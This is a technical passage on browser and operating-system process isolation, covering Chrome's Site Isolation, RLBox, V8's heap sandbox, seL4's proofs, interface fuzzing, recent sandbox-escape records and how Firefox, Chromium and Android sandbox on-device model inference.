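Chrome's original design protected the user's computer from websites but gave websites little protection from one another. A renderer process often held several sites at once, so a malicious page could embed a bank's page, take over the renderer they shared, and read the bank's data from memory. The discovery of Spectre meant that an attacker might not need a browser bug, because Spectre lets code infer data elsewhere in its own process from the side effects of the processor's speculative execution.

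Site Isolation limits each renderer to documents from one site. A site is the scheme plus the registrable domain, so https://mail.example.com and https://shop.example.com belong to the same site but have different origins. Reis and colleagues isolated sites rather than origins because some pages change their origin at runtime to work with related pages, and stricter isolation could have broken as many as 13.4% of page loads. Site Isolation therefore does not protect origins within the same site from each other.

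The largest change was splitting single pages across processes, since a page's embedded frames may come from many sites. Rendering code had always relied on being able to walk through every frame on a page, for example to paint it or search its text. The implementation took almost 450,000 lines of code. To keep sensitive data out of the wrong renderer, the browser also filters web pages and data files from other sites before they arrive. Many servers mislabel scripts, so the browser checks a file's contents as well as its stated type. This reduced the share of blocked responses from 20% to under 1%. Images and scripts from other sites still get through, because ordinary pages depend on them.

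To measure the cost, Reis and colleagues compared equal groups of Chrome users on Windows for two weeks in October 2018, with Site Isolation on for one group and off for the other:

| Measure | Without Site Isolation | With Site Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Renderer processes, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 |
| Total browser memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
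| Total browser memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |

Total memory use rose by 9–13%, far less than the number of processes did, because each renderer had less to do. Median memory per renderer fell by about half. The time until a page first showed content rose by at most 2.25% across all page loads. Chrome limits this delay by starting a new renderer while it waits for the network, and it usually keeps a spare one ready. These measures help less when the user presses the back button, because the page often comes from a local cache. For the faster quarter of these loads, the time rose from 177 to 227 milliseconds.

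The increase in memory use varies widely around the averages. In laboratory tests of single pages, it was 5% for Amazon's home page but 89% for a gaming site that needed ten processes. The averages also do not predict the resources an advisor process would need, because Site Isolation divides work that the browser already did, whereas an advisor adds its own model and inference code. The field test suggests that a browser can tolerate more processes, but it is weaker evidence that any particular new process would use few resources.

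Chromium turned Site Isolation on for all desktop sites in Chrome 67. It initially helped against Spectre but not against an attacker running code in the renderer, because the browser process did not check enough requests. By Chrome 77, the desktop version protected against such attackers too. Chrome 77 also brought a limited form of Site Isolation to Android, starting with sites that users log in to, because these hold the most private data. To save memory, Chromium on Android gives only some sites their own processes, and it requires about 2 GB of RAM for any isolation at all.

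Firefox has a comparable design. An unsandboxed parent process manages the browser, content processes handle websites, and other processes handle graphics and media. Firefox used to distribute all sites among a fixed number of content processes, normally eight, so unrelated sites could share one. Mozilla's Fission project gave each site its own process, a change that began rolling out to desktop users with Firefox 94 in 2021. Firefox's processes exchange messages through interfaces written in IPDL, a language that serves much the same purpose as Mojo's interface definitions. In their survey, Lefeuvre and colleagues treat site isolation in Chrome, Firefox and the smaller browser Epiphany as one design implemented differently.

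### Hardening inside a process

Browser developers can't put every font or audio library in its own process, and frequent messages between processes would slow the browser down, so they also use techniques that limit damage within a process. Some of these techniques can replace a process boundary for certain code, while others only make an existing process harder to exploit.

#### RLBox

Firefox confines small third-party libraries with RLBox, which Shravan Narayan and colleagues developed as a research project. Mozilla compiles each library to WebAssembly, a portable code format with strict memory rules, and then to ordinary machine code. The compiled library can access only a region of memory set aside for it and can call only permitted functions outside the library. This technique is called software fault isolation.

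A browser that confines a library must also check the values the library returns. Suppose the invented phishing advisor's inference library returns a number from 0 to 3, which the browser uses to look up one of four labels in a table. A hijacked library could return 5,000 and make the browser read memory far outside the table. RLBox gives every value from the library a "tainted" type in C++, and code that uses a tainted number as a table index doesn't compile. To get an ordinary integer, the developer must first supply code that checks the number.

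RLBox can check some things itself, such as whether a pointer from the library refers to the library's own memory. It can also copy data out before checking it, so that the library can't change a value between the check and its use. Lefeuvre and colleagues classify RLBox as a guided method, because developers still decide where the boundary goes but the tool finds the places that need checks. The compiler can make sure that a check exists, but not that it's correct, so the program will still compile if the developer accepts numbers up to 4 by mistake.

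The RLBox paper reports that sandboxing image, audio and video libraries in Firefox added modest overhead, with only a minor effect on page load times. The overhead depends on how often the browser calls a library and how much data they exchange. Overhead can still prevent adoption, and Lefeuvre and colleagues cite Mozilla's discussion of performance when it sandboxed the XML parser Expat.

RLBox can replace a separate process for a self-contained library that computes on its input and needs nothing from the operating system. An inference library for a small model might qualify. RLBox is less suitable for code that shares complicated data structures with its caller, or for a library that runs an attacker's code near another party's secrets. Chrome's developers concluded that compilers could not practically prevent every Spectre-type leak within a process, which is one reason they chose Site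 Isolation.

#### The V8 heap sandbox

V8, Chromium's JavaScript engine, translates a website's scripts into machine code while the page is open. If V8 makes a mistake, for example about the size of an array, the machine code it generates may read or write the wrong memory. Rewriting V8 in a memory-safe language wouldn't reliably prevent this, because the faulty access happens in the generated code.

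The V8 heap sandbox is designed to confine the damage from such mistakes to a reserved region of memory. Objects in the region refer to one another by their distance from its start instead of by full addresses, and they refer to anything outside it through entries in a protected table. An attacker who alters an object can then corrupt other objects in the region but should not be able to reach the rest of the process. V8's developers report an overhead of about 1% on typical workloads.

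The heap sandbox supplements the renderer's process sandbox but does not replace it. The website's own data lies inside the heap sandbox's memory region, and an attacker who escapes it is still in the renderer process. In its current guidance, Chromium values bugs that escape the heap sandbox more highly than bugs that corrupt memory inside it, but treats both as security bugs.

#### MiraclePtr

MiraclePtr targets use-after-free bugs, in which a program frees memory but keeps a pointer to it, then uses that pointer after an attacker has filled the memory with something else. Chromium's developers replaced many ordinary C++ pointers with a type that counts how many such pointers refer to each piece of memory. If the program frees the memory too early, the allocator overwrites it and does not reuse it until the last of those pointers is gone. The bug may still crash the browser, but it is much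 harder to exploit.

Google introduced MiraclePtr in 2022, expecting it to protect against about half of the use-after-free bugs in the browser process and to increase that process's memory use by roughly 4.5–6.5% on Windows. Chromium no longer counts a use-after-free as a security bug if MiraclePtr protects against it. MiraclePtr is especially useful in the browser process, which has no sandbox. But it doesn't restrict what code may read or do, so it can't replace a process boundary.

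#### Rust

Rewriting a component in Rust prevents most memory errors instead of containing them. Under the Rule of 2, this can replace a separate process for code that parses hostile input, as it did for Chromium's JSON parser. Chromium has since replaced the C library FreeType with Skrifa, a Rust library, for much of its web font handling. Firefox has used a CSS engine written in Rust since 2017. Calling Rust code within the same process has about the same overhead as any other function call, so developers avoid both the memory use of a new process and the delay of sending messages.

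Rewriting a component in Rust does not limit what data it can access or what it can do. Memory errors in C++ code in the same process can also still corrupt or expose the component's data. Keeping the phishing advisor from reading saved passwords, or other components from accessing the pages it reads, therefore requires a separate process or a sandbox such as RLBox.

### Why separation is still rare

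Browsers and OpenSSH are unusual in being split into processes. To find out how common such designs are, Lefeuvre and colleagues compared research with deployed software. For the research, they started with 9,083 papers from leading conferences between 2003 and 2023 and narrowed these to 96 by reading titles and then abstracts. They then followed references and added works they already knew, bringing the total to 211.

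For deployed software, the researchers took the 1,520 programs in the Debian Linux archive with more than 1,000 recorded installations and searched their source code for words such as "sandbox" and "privilege". This produced 361 candidates, most of which either restricted the whole program or used the words in another sense. Only 19 of the 1,520 programs (1.3%) were divided into parts with different privileges. The researchers added 37 more programs from the same developers and five from other sources, for a total of 61.

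More than 40 of the 61 programs come from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers specialise in security, so they are less varied than a set of that size might be. The search also did not cover phone apps and could have missed programs that use different vocabulary. Neither problem is likely to change the main finding that separation is rare and concentrated among developers with security expertise. It would still be rare with the 37 extra programs included.

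Developers drew the boundaries by hand in nearly all of these programs, although research on automating the task dates back to at least 2004. That year, Brumley and Song presented Privtrans, which could reproduce OpenSSH's separation automatically from a few annotations in the source code. Of the programs discussed here, only Firefox, in its use of RLBox, had substantial help from a tool.

A major obstacle to splitting programs automatically is that a tool can detect which code uses which data, but not why. In OpenSSH, the code that handles unauthenticated clients needs signatures made with the private key, so a tool that tracks data flow might put that code and the key in the same compartment. A programmer would know to keep the key in a separate compartment and have the code request signatures from it. Tools that analyse source code without running it tend to grant too many privileges,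 because they have to allow for everything the program might do. Tools that analyse a running program can grant too few, because the observed runs may not include rare cases, and the program then breaks when one occurs. Rules written by hand can also be too strict. OpenSSH, for example, has failed because its sandbox blocked a system call it needed.

Research tools also tend to solve a different problem from the one developers have. All the automated tools in the survey divide a program by its code, whereas browsers and web servers often need to divide it by data. Most deployed designs aim to keep the rest of the program running after one part fails, but few research systems attempt this.

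Poor performance has also discouraged separation. Early versions of Windows NT kept the graphics system apart from the rest of the kernel, but Microsoft combined them in version 4.0 because separation was too slow. Faster hardware has since made process boundaries more practical, and more programs in the survey added separation later, as OpenSSH and Firefox did, than had it from the start. Even so, nearly all the programs have only two or three kinds of compartment, because each new boundary needs an expert to design it and keep it safe as the program changes.

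A learned advisor is easier to separate than most existing code. The hypothetical phishing classifier takes in a page or a few numbers and returns a label. It doesn't need to change identity while running, as OpenSSH's child does, or share a frame tree with the rest of the browser. The developers can keep it easy to separate by defining its messages before other code depends on the model's internal data.

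## What a process boundary guarantees and how it fails

Suppose the browser runs its phishing advisor in a separate sandboxed process, and an attacker takes over that process. The sandbox contains the attacker only if the hardware works as specified, the kernel enforces its access rules, the broker applies the right restrictions, and the host checks incoming messages correctly. If so, the compromised advisor can make only the permitted system calls and send only the permitted messages. A permitted message can still contain a wrong label, so the host also needs rules for acting on advice.

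### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

A process boundary protects integrity better than it protects confidentiality or availability. A compromised advisor cannot write to the browser's memory, so it can't change the code that determines whether a warning appears. Lefeuvre and colleagues describe integrity as a prerequisite for the other two properties. An attacker who could overwrite the browser's memory could make the browser leak its secrets or stop running.

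The process boundary gives a more limited guarantee of confidentiality. The advisor can't read the browser's memory, but it still holds whatever the browser sent it. If the browser sends whole pages, an attacker who controls the advisor can read a bank balance without escaping the sandbox. The attacker then only needs to send it out, either in a permitted message or through an indirect effect such as timing.

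Availability is the weakest of the three. The browser keeps running if the advisor crashes, but a compromised advisor can stop answering or use up processor time and memory. Chromium's *Security for Agents* does not count denial of service as a security bug, even when it crashes the browser. A team that needs availability must therefore provide it separately, for example by giving the phishing advisor a time limit and treating a late answer as *unknown*.

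### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base of the phishing advisor's sandbox includes the processor, the kernel and its drivers, and the browser process, which contains the broker and the code that unpacks messages. It also includes the compiler that built this software. The model and its inference library are outside the trusted computing base, so developers can replace the library with a buggier one without weakening the boundary. An attacker would then have a better chance of getting into the advisor's process.

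If the hardware doesn't behave as assumed, the boundary can fail even when all the software is correct. Spectre, for example, breaks confidentiality. Hardware can also break integrity, because some devices read and write memory without going through the processor, and a faulty or malicious one could overwrite the kernel.

A kernel flaw is usually worse. If the advisor can reach the flaw through a permitted system call, the attacker may gain the kernel's powers, and then integrity, confidentiality and availability fail for every program on the machine. Sandboxes therefore block system calls that a process doesn't need, even ones that look harmless.

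The broker can fail through a bug or a bad rule. A memory error in the browser process could let the attacker do anything the user's account can do. A rule that mistakenly lets the advisor read a folder of documents exposes only that folder, but no crash or error message will reveal the mistake. The broker can also become a confused deputy, a privileged program that misuses its authority on behalf of a less privileged one. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind that went unnoticed in Chrome for more than 13 years. It would have let a compromised renderer trick the browser into reading local files.

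The last premise, that the host checks messages correctly, depends most on the people who build the advisor. They can't repair the processor or the kernel, but they write the code that reads the advisor's replies.

### What seL4's proofs establish

Mathematical proof largely replaces trust in the case of seL4, a small kernel. seL4 is a microkernel, so it leaves drivers, file systems and most other services to ordinary processes. Its developers wrote a precise specification of what the kernel should do, then proved that the code meets it using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof.

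The seL4 project describes its case for isolation as a set of layered proofs. A proof of functional correctness shows that the C code does what the specification requires and nothing else. On some processors, a further proof shows that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Separate security proofs show that a kernel meeting the specification enforces integrity, confidentiality and availability. Together, the proofs establish that a program running on seL4 cannot, without authorisation, modify another program's data, learn its information or interfere with its access to resources.

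These results apply only if the system is set up correctly. For example, integrity requires that the isolated components have no write access to each other, and confidentiality holds between threads only if they are in security domains that the kernel schedules separately. The available proofs also differ between processors and configurations.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the project takes for granted. The hardware must work as modelled, and the developers must have correctly written about 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm processors) and 1,200 lines of code that run at startup. Devices that access memory directly must be absent or well behaved, which in practice means that someone has to verify their drivers too. The confidentiality proof covers data stored in the kernel but not leaks through timing.

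Experience suggests that the remaining risk lies in these assumptions. The project reports no functional correctness defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code since it completed that proof in 2009. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including startup code and assumptions about hardware, and in configurations without proofs, such as the one for multicore processors. This is the project's own record, but luck or light use can't easily explain the difference, because the verified and unverified parts run together.

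Mainstream kernels have nothing comparable, mainly because of their size. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, much of it for drivers that run with the kernel's full privileges. Someone would have to specify what all of this code should do, prove that it does so, and update the proofs as thousands of developers change it. Browser makers can't simply switch to seL4, because people want to run their existing software, which is written for mainstream operating systems, and because ordinary computers and phones have multicore processors.

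Even a verified kernel would establish only one of the four premises. It would correctly deliver a malformed message from the advisor to the browser, and the browser could mishandle it.

### Malformed replies

When developers split an existing program, ordinary function calls become messages from a component that may be hostile. The calling code often still trusts the values it gets back. For example, it may accept a length without checking it or write to a memory address that the other component supplied. A compromised component can then cause damage through the host's own code, without breaking through the boundary.

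Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*, measured how common such flaws are. They built ConfFuzz, a fuzzer, which is a tool that feeds a program altered data and watches for crashes. Most fuzzers alter files or network traffic, but ConfFuzz alters the values that pass between two parts of the same program:

1. It finds the functions through which the two parts communicate, and the types of their arguments and results.
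2. While the program runs a normal task, it changes some of those values, for instance by replacing a small number with the largest possible one.
3. If the part it is attacking crashes, it checks whether the crash is new and tries to reproduce it.
4. It removes unnecessary changes until it has the smallest set that still causes the crash.

The researchers tested 25 popular programs and 36 interfaces in 39 combinations and found 629 distinct flaws. In 31 combinations, the hostile part was the sandboxed one, as an advisor would be, and these produced 379 of the flaws. The other 250 came from safeboxes, which protect a component from a hostile program. Only three combinations had no flaws. More than three quarters of the combinations had at least one flaw that made the victim write to memory incorrectly, and in about two thirds of these write flaws the attacker could choose the address.

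These numbers don't predict how many flaws a carefully designed boundary will have. The programs were unmodified, and their developers had never intended most of the interfaces to protect one part of the program from another. A crash also doesn't prove that an attack is possible. On the other hand, ConfFuzz missed some kinds of flaw because it didn't look for leaked data or for values that change between being checked and being used. Researchers working on 12 tools had already proposed 16 of the 39 combinations as good places to split a program, but only two of those tools protected against any of these flaws. ConfFuzz also found a decade-old, low-impact flaw in the widely used separation between the Nginx web server's privileged and unprivileged processes.

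The number of functions in an interface had almost no correlation with the number of flaws. The Apache web server passes requests to one of its add-on modules through a single function, yet this interface had 71 flaws. The function passes a record with more than 75 fields, many of which point to the server's internal data. The researchers found about a fifth as many flaws when they drew the boundary around the library that the module uses to do the same job. An interface for writing XML files had 47 functions and no flaws, because data flowed only into the library.

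An advisor has to return something, but the phishing advisor can return as little as one number that stands for a label. If the developers add a written explanation, a list of suspicious links and a block of shared memory, the browser has much more to check. The study's design advice is to let the trusted side allocate memory, copy anything shared before checking it, and avoid passing data that nobody can check.

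The browser should check the phishing advisor's whole reply before using any of it, even to log an error. About 42% of the crashes required more than one altered value. Often one false value, such as an error code, sent the program into its error-handling code, which then used another corrupted value. In about a third of the sandbox cases, the hostile part crashed more than one component, usually because the host had passed a bad value along.

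### How Chromium reviews messages

Chromium's *Mojo/IPC Security Review Reference* (dcheng, ajgo and colleagues, 2022) tells reviewers checking for such flaws to work out which of the two processes is less trustworthy and assume that an attacker controls it completely. The reviewer then asks what happens if a size is negative, calls arrive in the wrong order, or the sender names a file or website that it has no right to use. These cases matter even if the sender's normal code would never produce them.

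The reviewers prefer interfaces whose design makes some attacks impossible. If each web page has its own channel to the browser process, messages don't need to include the page's origin, so a compromised renderer can't lie about it. A fixed list of values is safer than free text when only a few answers make sense. If one method must run before another, the first can create the channel for the second, so a caller can't use them in the wrong order.

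When a message is invalid, the privileged process should reject it and close the channel without crashing. If the message came from a renderer, the browser process also terminates the renderer. A common bug is to report a bad message and then continue processing it.

Mojo automatically checks that each message matches its declared format, but a valid format doesn't guarantee a sensible value. Suppose the phishing advisor's developers declare the four labels and add a fifth entry to mark the end of the list. Mojo would accept the fifth value, and the browser might then look up a label that doesn't exist. The review guide discourages placeholders like this and describes an actual Chromium bug in which the automatic check wasn't enough for a list that contained them.

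Reviewers have still missed at least one sandbox escape, because it wasn't clear to them that renderers would be able to use a new interface. Chromium now generally requires developers to submit a new interface together with the code that uses it, so that reviewers can see the whole path.

### The record in 2025 and 2026

Chrome and Firefox have the best-documented process boundaries in everyday software, and people regularly find ways through them. Codekeeper counts eight Chrome flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before Google had fixed them, two of them sandbox escapes. *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the 2026 total had also reached eight by November 10. One of these allowed attackers to run code only inside the sandbox (Poireault, 2026, *Google Releases Patch for Chrome Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild*). Later in November,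 Google fixed another critical sandbox escape (WindowsForum, 2026, *Chrome Critical Update Fixes CVE-2026-134401 Sandbox Escape*).

Some of the most serious escapes involve no memory error. Alex Gough, a Chrome security engineer, discusses two from 2025 in the talk *Responding to an ITW Chrome Sandbox Escape (Twice!)*. Both were logic bugs, where the code ran as written but the design allowed something it shouldn't have. Attackers had used one of them. Rewriting the same logic in Rust wouldn't necessarily have prevented either.

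Browser makers pay large rewards for reports of sandbox escapes. In 2024 Google raised its maximum reward for a single Chrome flaw to $250,000, for running code in the browser process or another unsandboxed process (Google, 2025). It offered more if the attack didn't require taking over a renderer first. In 2025 Google paid $250,000 for the other escape that Gough discusses, according to SecurityWeek. It paid over 100 researchers more than $3.7 million for Chrome flaws that year, heise online reported. Mozilla pays up to $20,000 for a Firefox sandbox flaw, according to TechCrunch's *How Anthropic’s Mythos has rewritten Firefox’s approach to cybersecurity*. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) now limits the top category to attacks that compromise the parent process.

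In 2026, AI models greatly increased the number of flaws that browser developers found. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) covered an early result in March. Mozilla then built its own system, in which a model looks for a bug in a given file and writes a test to demonstrate it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox's developers fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found 271 of the bugs fixed in April's Firefox 150 release, and Mozilla rated 180 of those high severity.

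Mozilla doesn't say how many of these bugs were sandbox escapes, but it published 12 of the reports as examples. At least four describe ways for a compromised content process to attack the parent process, and another describes a gap in RLBox's checks on values that it copies out of a confined library. In one of the four, a content process could choose an image for the parent to decode. This would allow an escape only if the image decoder also had a flaw, but Chromium's Rule of 2 forbids this kind of arrangement.

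Google's totals rose similarly. Chrome 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 major releases combined. Google's release notes list another 370 for Chrome 151 (2026) and 327 for Chrome 152 (2026). These figures also cover all security bugs, not just escapes. The 13-year-old escape was an early discovery of Google's AI system. Outside researchers were also finding more bugs, and by March 2026 the Chrome team had received more bug reports than in all of 2025.

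Faster discovery also helps attackers, who can study a published fix and exploit the flaw before users update. Chrome's fixes used to appear in its public source code weeks before most users received them. Google is moving to weekly security updates and is testing two a week. It is also developing a way to replace renderer and GPU processes with corrected versions without restarting the whole browser, which process separation makes possible.

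### Does isolation fail, or does it slow attackers down?

One could conclude from this record that process isolation fails regularly. Attackers escaped Chrome's sandbox in 2025 even though Google has more security engineers than nearly any other software maker. It now seems that few flaws were known in earlier years partly because searches were limited. Mozilla notes that sandbox escapes are notoriously hard to find with fuzzers and that AI models cover this part of the code much more thoroughly. A 13-year-old flaw in a heavily audited browser suggests that smaller projects have many more.

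Browser makers interpret the record differently. Mozilla points out that a single serious bug usually isn't enough to compromise Firefox, because the attacker gets control only of a sandboxed process that belongs to one site. Its AI system started with that control when it looked for escapes, because it was allowed to rewrite the code that runs in the sandboxed process. Each escape it found is therefore only part of an attack, and a real attacker would first need another flaw to take control of the process. Google argues that finding and fixing more bugs is not a sign of failure.

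The second interpretation fits the evidence better. Chrome fixed far more flaws in 2026 than in 2025, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose little. The number of fixes mainly measures how hard people are searching. The number of exploited flaws is a better measure of harm, although it leaves out undetected attacks. Mozilla also has direct evidence that hardening the privileged side works. After several researchers escaped the sandbox by altering shared JavaScript objects in the parent process, Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default. According to its logs, the AI models often tried the same approach and failed.

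How much protection a sandbox adds by requiring two flaws instead of one depends on how easily attackers can find them. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of finding a usable flaw in a sandboxed process and, independently, a 10% chance of finding an escape. The chance of finding both is 2%. If better tools double each chance, the combined chance rises to 8%. Without a sandbox, the first flaw would be enough, so the attacker's chance would rise from 20% to 40%. The sandbox still helps, but it now reduces the attacker's chance by a factor of five instead of ten. Developers can reverse this by finding and fixing flaws on both sides of the boundary before attackers do.

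The phishing advisor should be harder to escape from than a renderer. A renderer needs many interfaces to display the web, and each is a possible route into the browser process. The advisor needs only one, and its replies can be single numbers. This advantage disappears if the developers run the advisor in a general-purpose process that offers it the same interfaces as a renderer. The advisor is also no better isolated against kernel flaws unless its sandbox permits fewer system calls than a renderer's.

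## Running a learned model in its own process

A process that runs a learned model can in principle be tightly sandboxed, because it rarely needs to open files, use the network or draw on the screen. In practice, though, the model file may take up several gigabytes, a large model is slow without the graphics processor (GPU), and few computers have enough memory to give every website or app its own copy.

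Chromium, Firefox and Android each have a dedicated process for running learned models. The table compares these processes, based on a service definition from Chromium (2023), Mozilla's *HWInference*, and AOSP Books' *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, a guide to Android's source code.

| | Firefox: HWInference | Chromium: on-device model service | Android: isolated inference service |
|---|---|---|---|
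| What it may access | Computation and graphics hardware, but not the display or fonts | About the same as the GPU process | Files that the system passes to it, but no network or app storage |
| Who starts it | The parent process | The browser process | Android's system server |
| How it gets the model | As an open file | As open files | As open files from a companion service |
| What crosses the boundary | Audio or text in, text out | Prompts in, text and safety scores out | Requests in, answers and requests for more data out |
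| What happens on a crash | Firefox starts a new process when one is next needed, up to a limit | Chrome starts a new process, but gives up after three crashes | The calling app survives, and the companion service gets a notice when the isolated process starts again |

All three pass the model as an open file, the same way OpenSSH's monitor passes terminals. The receiving process can read that file without permission to open any others, and the sender doesn't have to copy gigabytes of weights into a message.

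### Firefox's older inference process

Firefox first ran its models in ordinary content processes, the kind it uses for browser tabs. Its translation and image-description features used inference libraries compiled to WebAssembly, which need a JavaScript engine, so Firefox started a content process and loaded a web page containing the library. In 2024, Firefox 130 gave this kind of process its own type, "inference". The reasons in the bug report by tarek, *Add a new remote type `inference`*, were mostly practical. Firefox could kill the process after a timeout, and running out of memory wouldn't crash the browser. Mozilla's *Architecture* adds that Android may kill any process that uses too much memory, and that inference code should have as few privileges as possible.

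The parent process downloads models from an approved list of sources and stores them on disk. When the inference process needs a model, the parent process replies with the file's path, and the inference process opens the file itself. This keeps the weights out of IPC messages, but the inference process has to be able to open files in the model store. The inference process also needs some form of network access because it includes a component that can send requests to a model on a server.

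Mozilla later replaced the WebAssembly version of its main inference library with native C++, which was significantly faster according to *Two Years of Building AI in Firefox* (Ziade, 2025). But native code lacks the memory confinement that WebAssembly provides in RLBox, so security depends more on the process sandbox.

The JavaScript engine stayed in the process because a JavaScript library still prepares the model's input and interprets its output. In January 2026, Mozilla's engineers discussed the drawbacks of the process in *Enable GPU support for onnx-native*, a bug report by gregtatum. The process could not use the GPU, and they expected GPU support to make inference about ten times faster. One participant also attributed much of the process's overhead to loading the JavaScript engine and its dependencies, and noticed that the process loaded fonts.

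### The HWInference process

Firefox's newer process, HWInference, runs native inference libraries with hardware acceleration. It currently hosts parakeet.cpp for speech recognition and llama.cpp for generating text. It has no JavaScript engine, which removes a large target for attackers, but its GPU access adds another. The engineer who proposed it described a trade-off between not running JavaScript and being able to make more dangerous system calls than the older process.

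On macOS, HWInference has its own sandbox profile, which resembles the GPU process's but without access to the display server, fonts and other rendering features. Mozilla expects to tighten this profile by removing the process's ability to create executable code, which it doesn't need because it doesn't run JavaScript. On Windows and Linux, HWInference uses the same policy as Firefox's other utility processes. The engineers had planned dedicated policies for those systems too, but in November 2026 Mozilla still described the process as using the shared one.

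#### A speech-recognition request

Suppose a website wants to transcribe French speech, and the user has never used this feature before. Mozilla documents the following sequence:

1. The website's content process asks the parent process for a connection to HWInference. The parent process starts HWInference if necessary, and keeps it running while the content process has a connection.
2. The content process creates a message channel and gives one end to the parent process. The parent process forwards it to HWInference, along with its own identifier for the content process.
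3. The content process asks HWInference to install a model for the language tag "fr". It includes the number of the window that made the request, but it never names a model or a file.
4. HWInference looks up "fr" in a table compiled into Firefox and finds a model identifier. The lookup happens here because the best model may depend on the available hardware. HWInference then sends the parent process the model identifier, the window number and the content process's identifier.
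5. The parent process uses the same compiled-in data to find the exact model, version and file name. It rejects identifiers that aren't there.
6. The parent process checks that the window belongs to that content process. Without this check, a compromised content process could make the request appear to come from another tab.
7. The parent process displays a prompt on the window's tab and downloads the model only if the user allows it. If the model were already on disk, there would be no prompt.
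8. HWInference receives an open handle to the model file. Mozilla had to patch parakeet.cpp to accept one, as Mozilla's record of its changes to the library shows, because the sandboxed process can't open the file by its path.
9. The content process sends audio directly to HWInference, which returns text with timings. The parent process doesn't handle these messages.

A compromised content process therefore can't choose which file Firefox downloads or opens, or fake the user's consent. It can still send any audio to a C++ library, and the sandbox has to contain the damage if that library has a memory flaw.

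The check in step 6 is weaker against a compromised HWInference process. The parent process supplied the content process's identifier, but it gets the identifier back in a message from HWInference. Based on Mozilla's description, an attacker who controlled HWInference could probably substitute another identifier and make the prompt appear on the wrong tab. The attacker still couldn't answer the prompt or request a model outside the compiled-in table. The parent process could prevent this substitution by keeping its own record of which content process made each request.

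#### Separate processes for websites and browser features

In August 2026, Mozilla's *HWInference* described a single process that all content processes shared and that the browser's own AI features were expected to use too. By November there were two processes, one for web content and one for browser features such as text generation.

Content processes are the riskier clients because a malicious website may have taken one over. The browser's instance holds page text and prompts from every site its features handle. If one process served both the browser and content processes, a website could exploit a flaw in the speech library to read that data. With two processes, the attacker would also need to escape the sandbox.

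The two processes also have separate crash counters. Firefox stops restarting a process after a set number of unexpected crashes in a row, and a clean shutdown resets the count. A website that repeatedly crashes the web-facing process can disable speech recognition for other websites, but not the browser's own text generation. The limit also gives an attacker fewer attempts at an exploit that usually crashes the process.

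Different websites still share the web-facing instance. An attacker who compromises it from one site could listen to audio that another site is transcribing. Mozilla notes that developers could give each site or feature its own instance, but each instance would need memory for its own working data.

### Chromium's on-device model service

Chrome runs Gemini Nano, Google's small language model, in a similar process for both websites and browser features. *Looking Inside Chromium's On-Device AI Stack* (2026), by an engineer at Island, which makes a Chromium-based browser, explains that the code that executes the model is not part of the open-source project. Outsiders can read the definitions of the service's sandbox and messages, but they have to reverse-engineer the inference code.

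In Chromium, only the browser process may call the interface that loads models. The interface's definition describes the models as trusted and the data they process as untrustworthy, in line with Chromium's guidelines for large models. In the 2023 version, the browser process passed most of the model's files with a type that guarantees read-only access. The weights were an exception, which a comment in the code marked as something to fix. With write access to the weights, an attacker who compromised one session could alter the model for later ones.

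The model service has a weaker sandbox than the tight type that Chromium's list of sandbox types recommends for services that only compute. Its sandbox is equivalent to the GPU process's because the service uses the same hardware. According to Chromium's *Unsandboxed Processes by Platform*, the service had no sandbox on Android, or on Linux apart from ChromeOS. That table was current for Chrome 128, more than 20 versions ago, so this may have changed.

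#### How sessions are kept apart

A feature that needs the model contacts a broker in the browser process. In the Chromium (2025) interface, the broker arranges a session and connects it to the model process. Prompts and answers can then travel directly between the feature and the model process, as in Firefox.

Each session has its own context. In the message definitions from Chromium (2023), the client can add text to the session's context and then run the model on a prompt. The answer arrives in pieces, with optional safety scores between 0 and 1. In that version, starting a new session cancelled the previous one. In the implementation from Chromium (2025), many sessions share one loaded model, and the service queues their tasks.

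This keeps one session's text out of another's answers as long as the code works correctly. But the sessions are C++ objects in the same process, with no boundary between their memory. The broker's list of features includes history search, scam detection, password changes and the Prompt API, which lets websites write their own prompts. A website that exploited a memory flaw through the Prompt API might therefore be able to read text from a history search. Mozilla's second HWInference process prevents this kind of attack.

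#### Crashes and missing models

The process boundary protects the rest of the browser when the model crashes. Die4Ever2005 (2025), in *model with expectedInputs*, reported crashes on a Windows computer to Google's discussion group for Chrome's built-in AI. The model loaded in 2.9 seconds, and the service crashed about two seconds later. The browser kept running, but after three crashes Chrome blocked the model until the developer restarted the browser.

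A Chrome engineer first suspected that a shortage of GPU memory was causing the crashes, but Die4Ever2005 found that they stopped when Chrome ran without its sandbox. An older version of Chrome with an older model had worked on the same computer, and Google fixed the problem by replacing the model about two weeks after the first report. The discussion doesn't establish the cause, but the sandbox may have blocked something that the replaced model needed. Developers should therefore test each new model inside the sandbox, even if the inference code hasn't changed.

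Another developer, Chieng, reports in *Summarizer API* (2025) that Chrome listed the model as available even though attempts to start a session failed. The status changed to unavailable only after repeated failures had brought the crash count to its limit of three. Chrome may also delete a model when disk space runs low, even while a prompt is running, according to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025). A host therefore has to handle such failures whenever it consults the model, even if an earlier check succeeded. The hypothetical phishing browser could treat each failure as *unknown*, as it does a late answer.

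### Android's isolated inference service

AOSP Books explains that on Android, the inference service runs in an "isolated process", which has no network access and can't read its own app's stored data. A companion service runs in an ordinary process with access to storage. It downloads models and gives the isolated process open files or read-only access to them.

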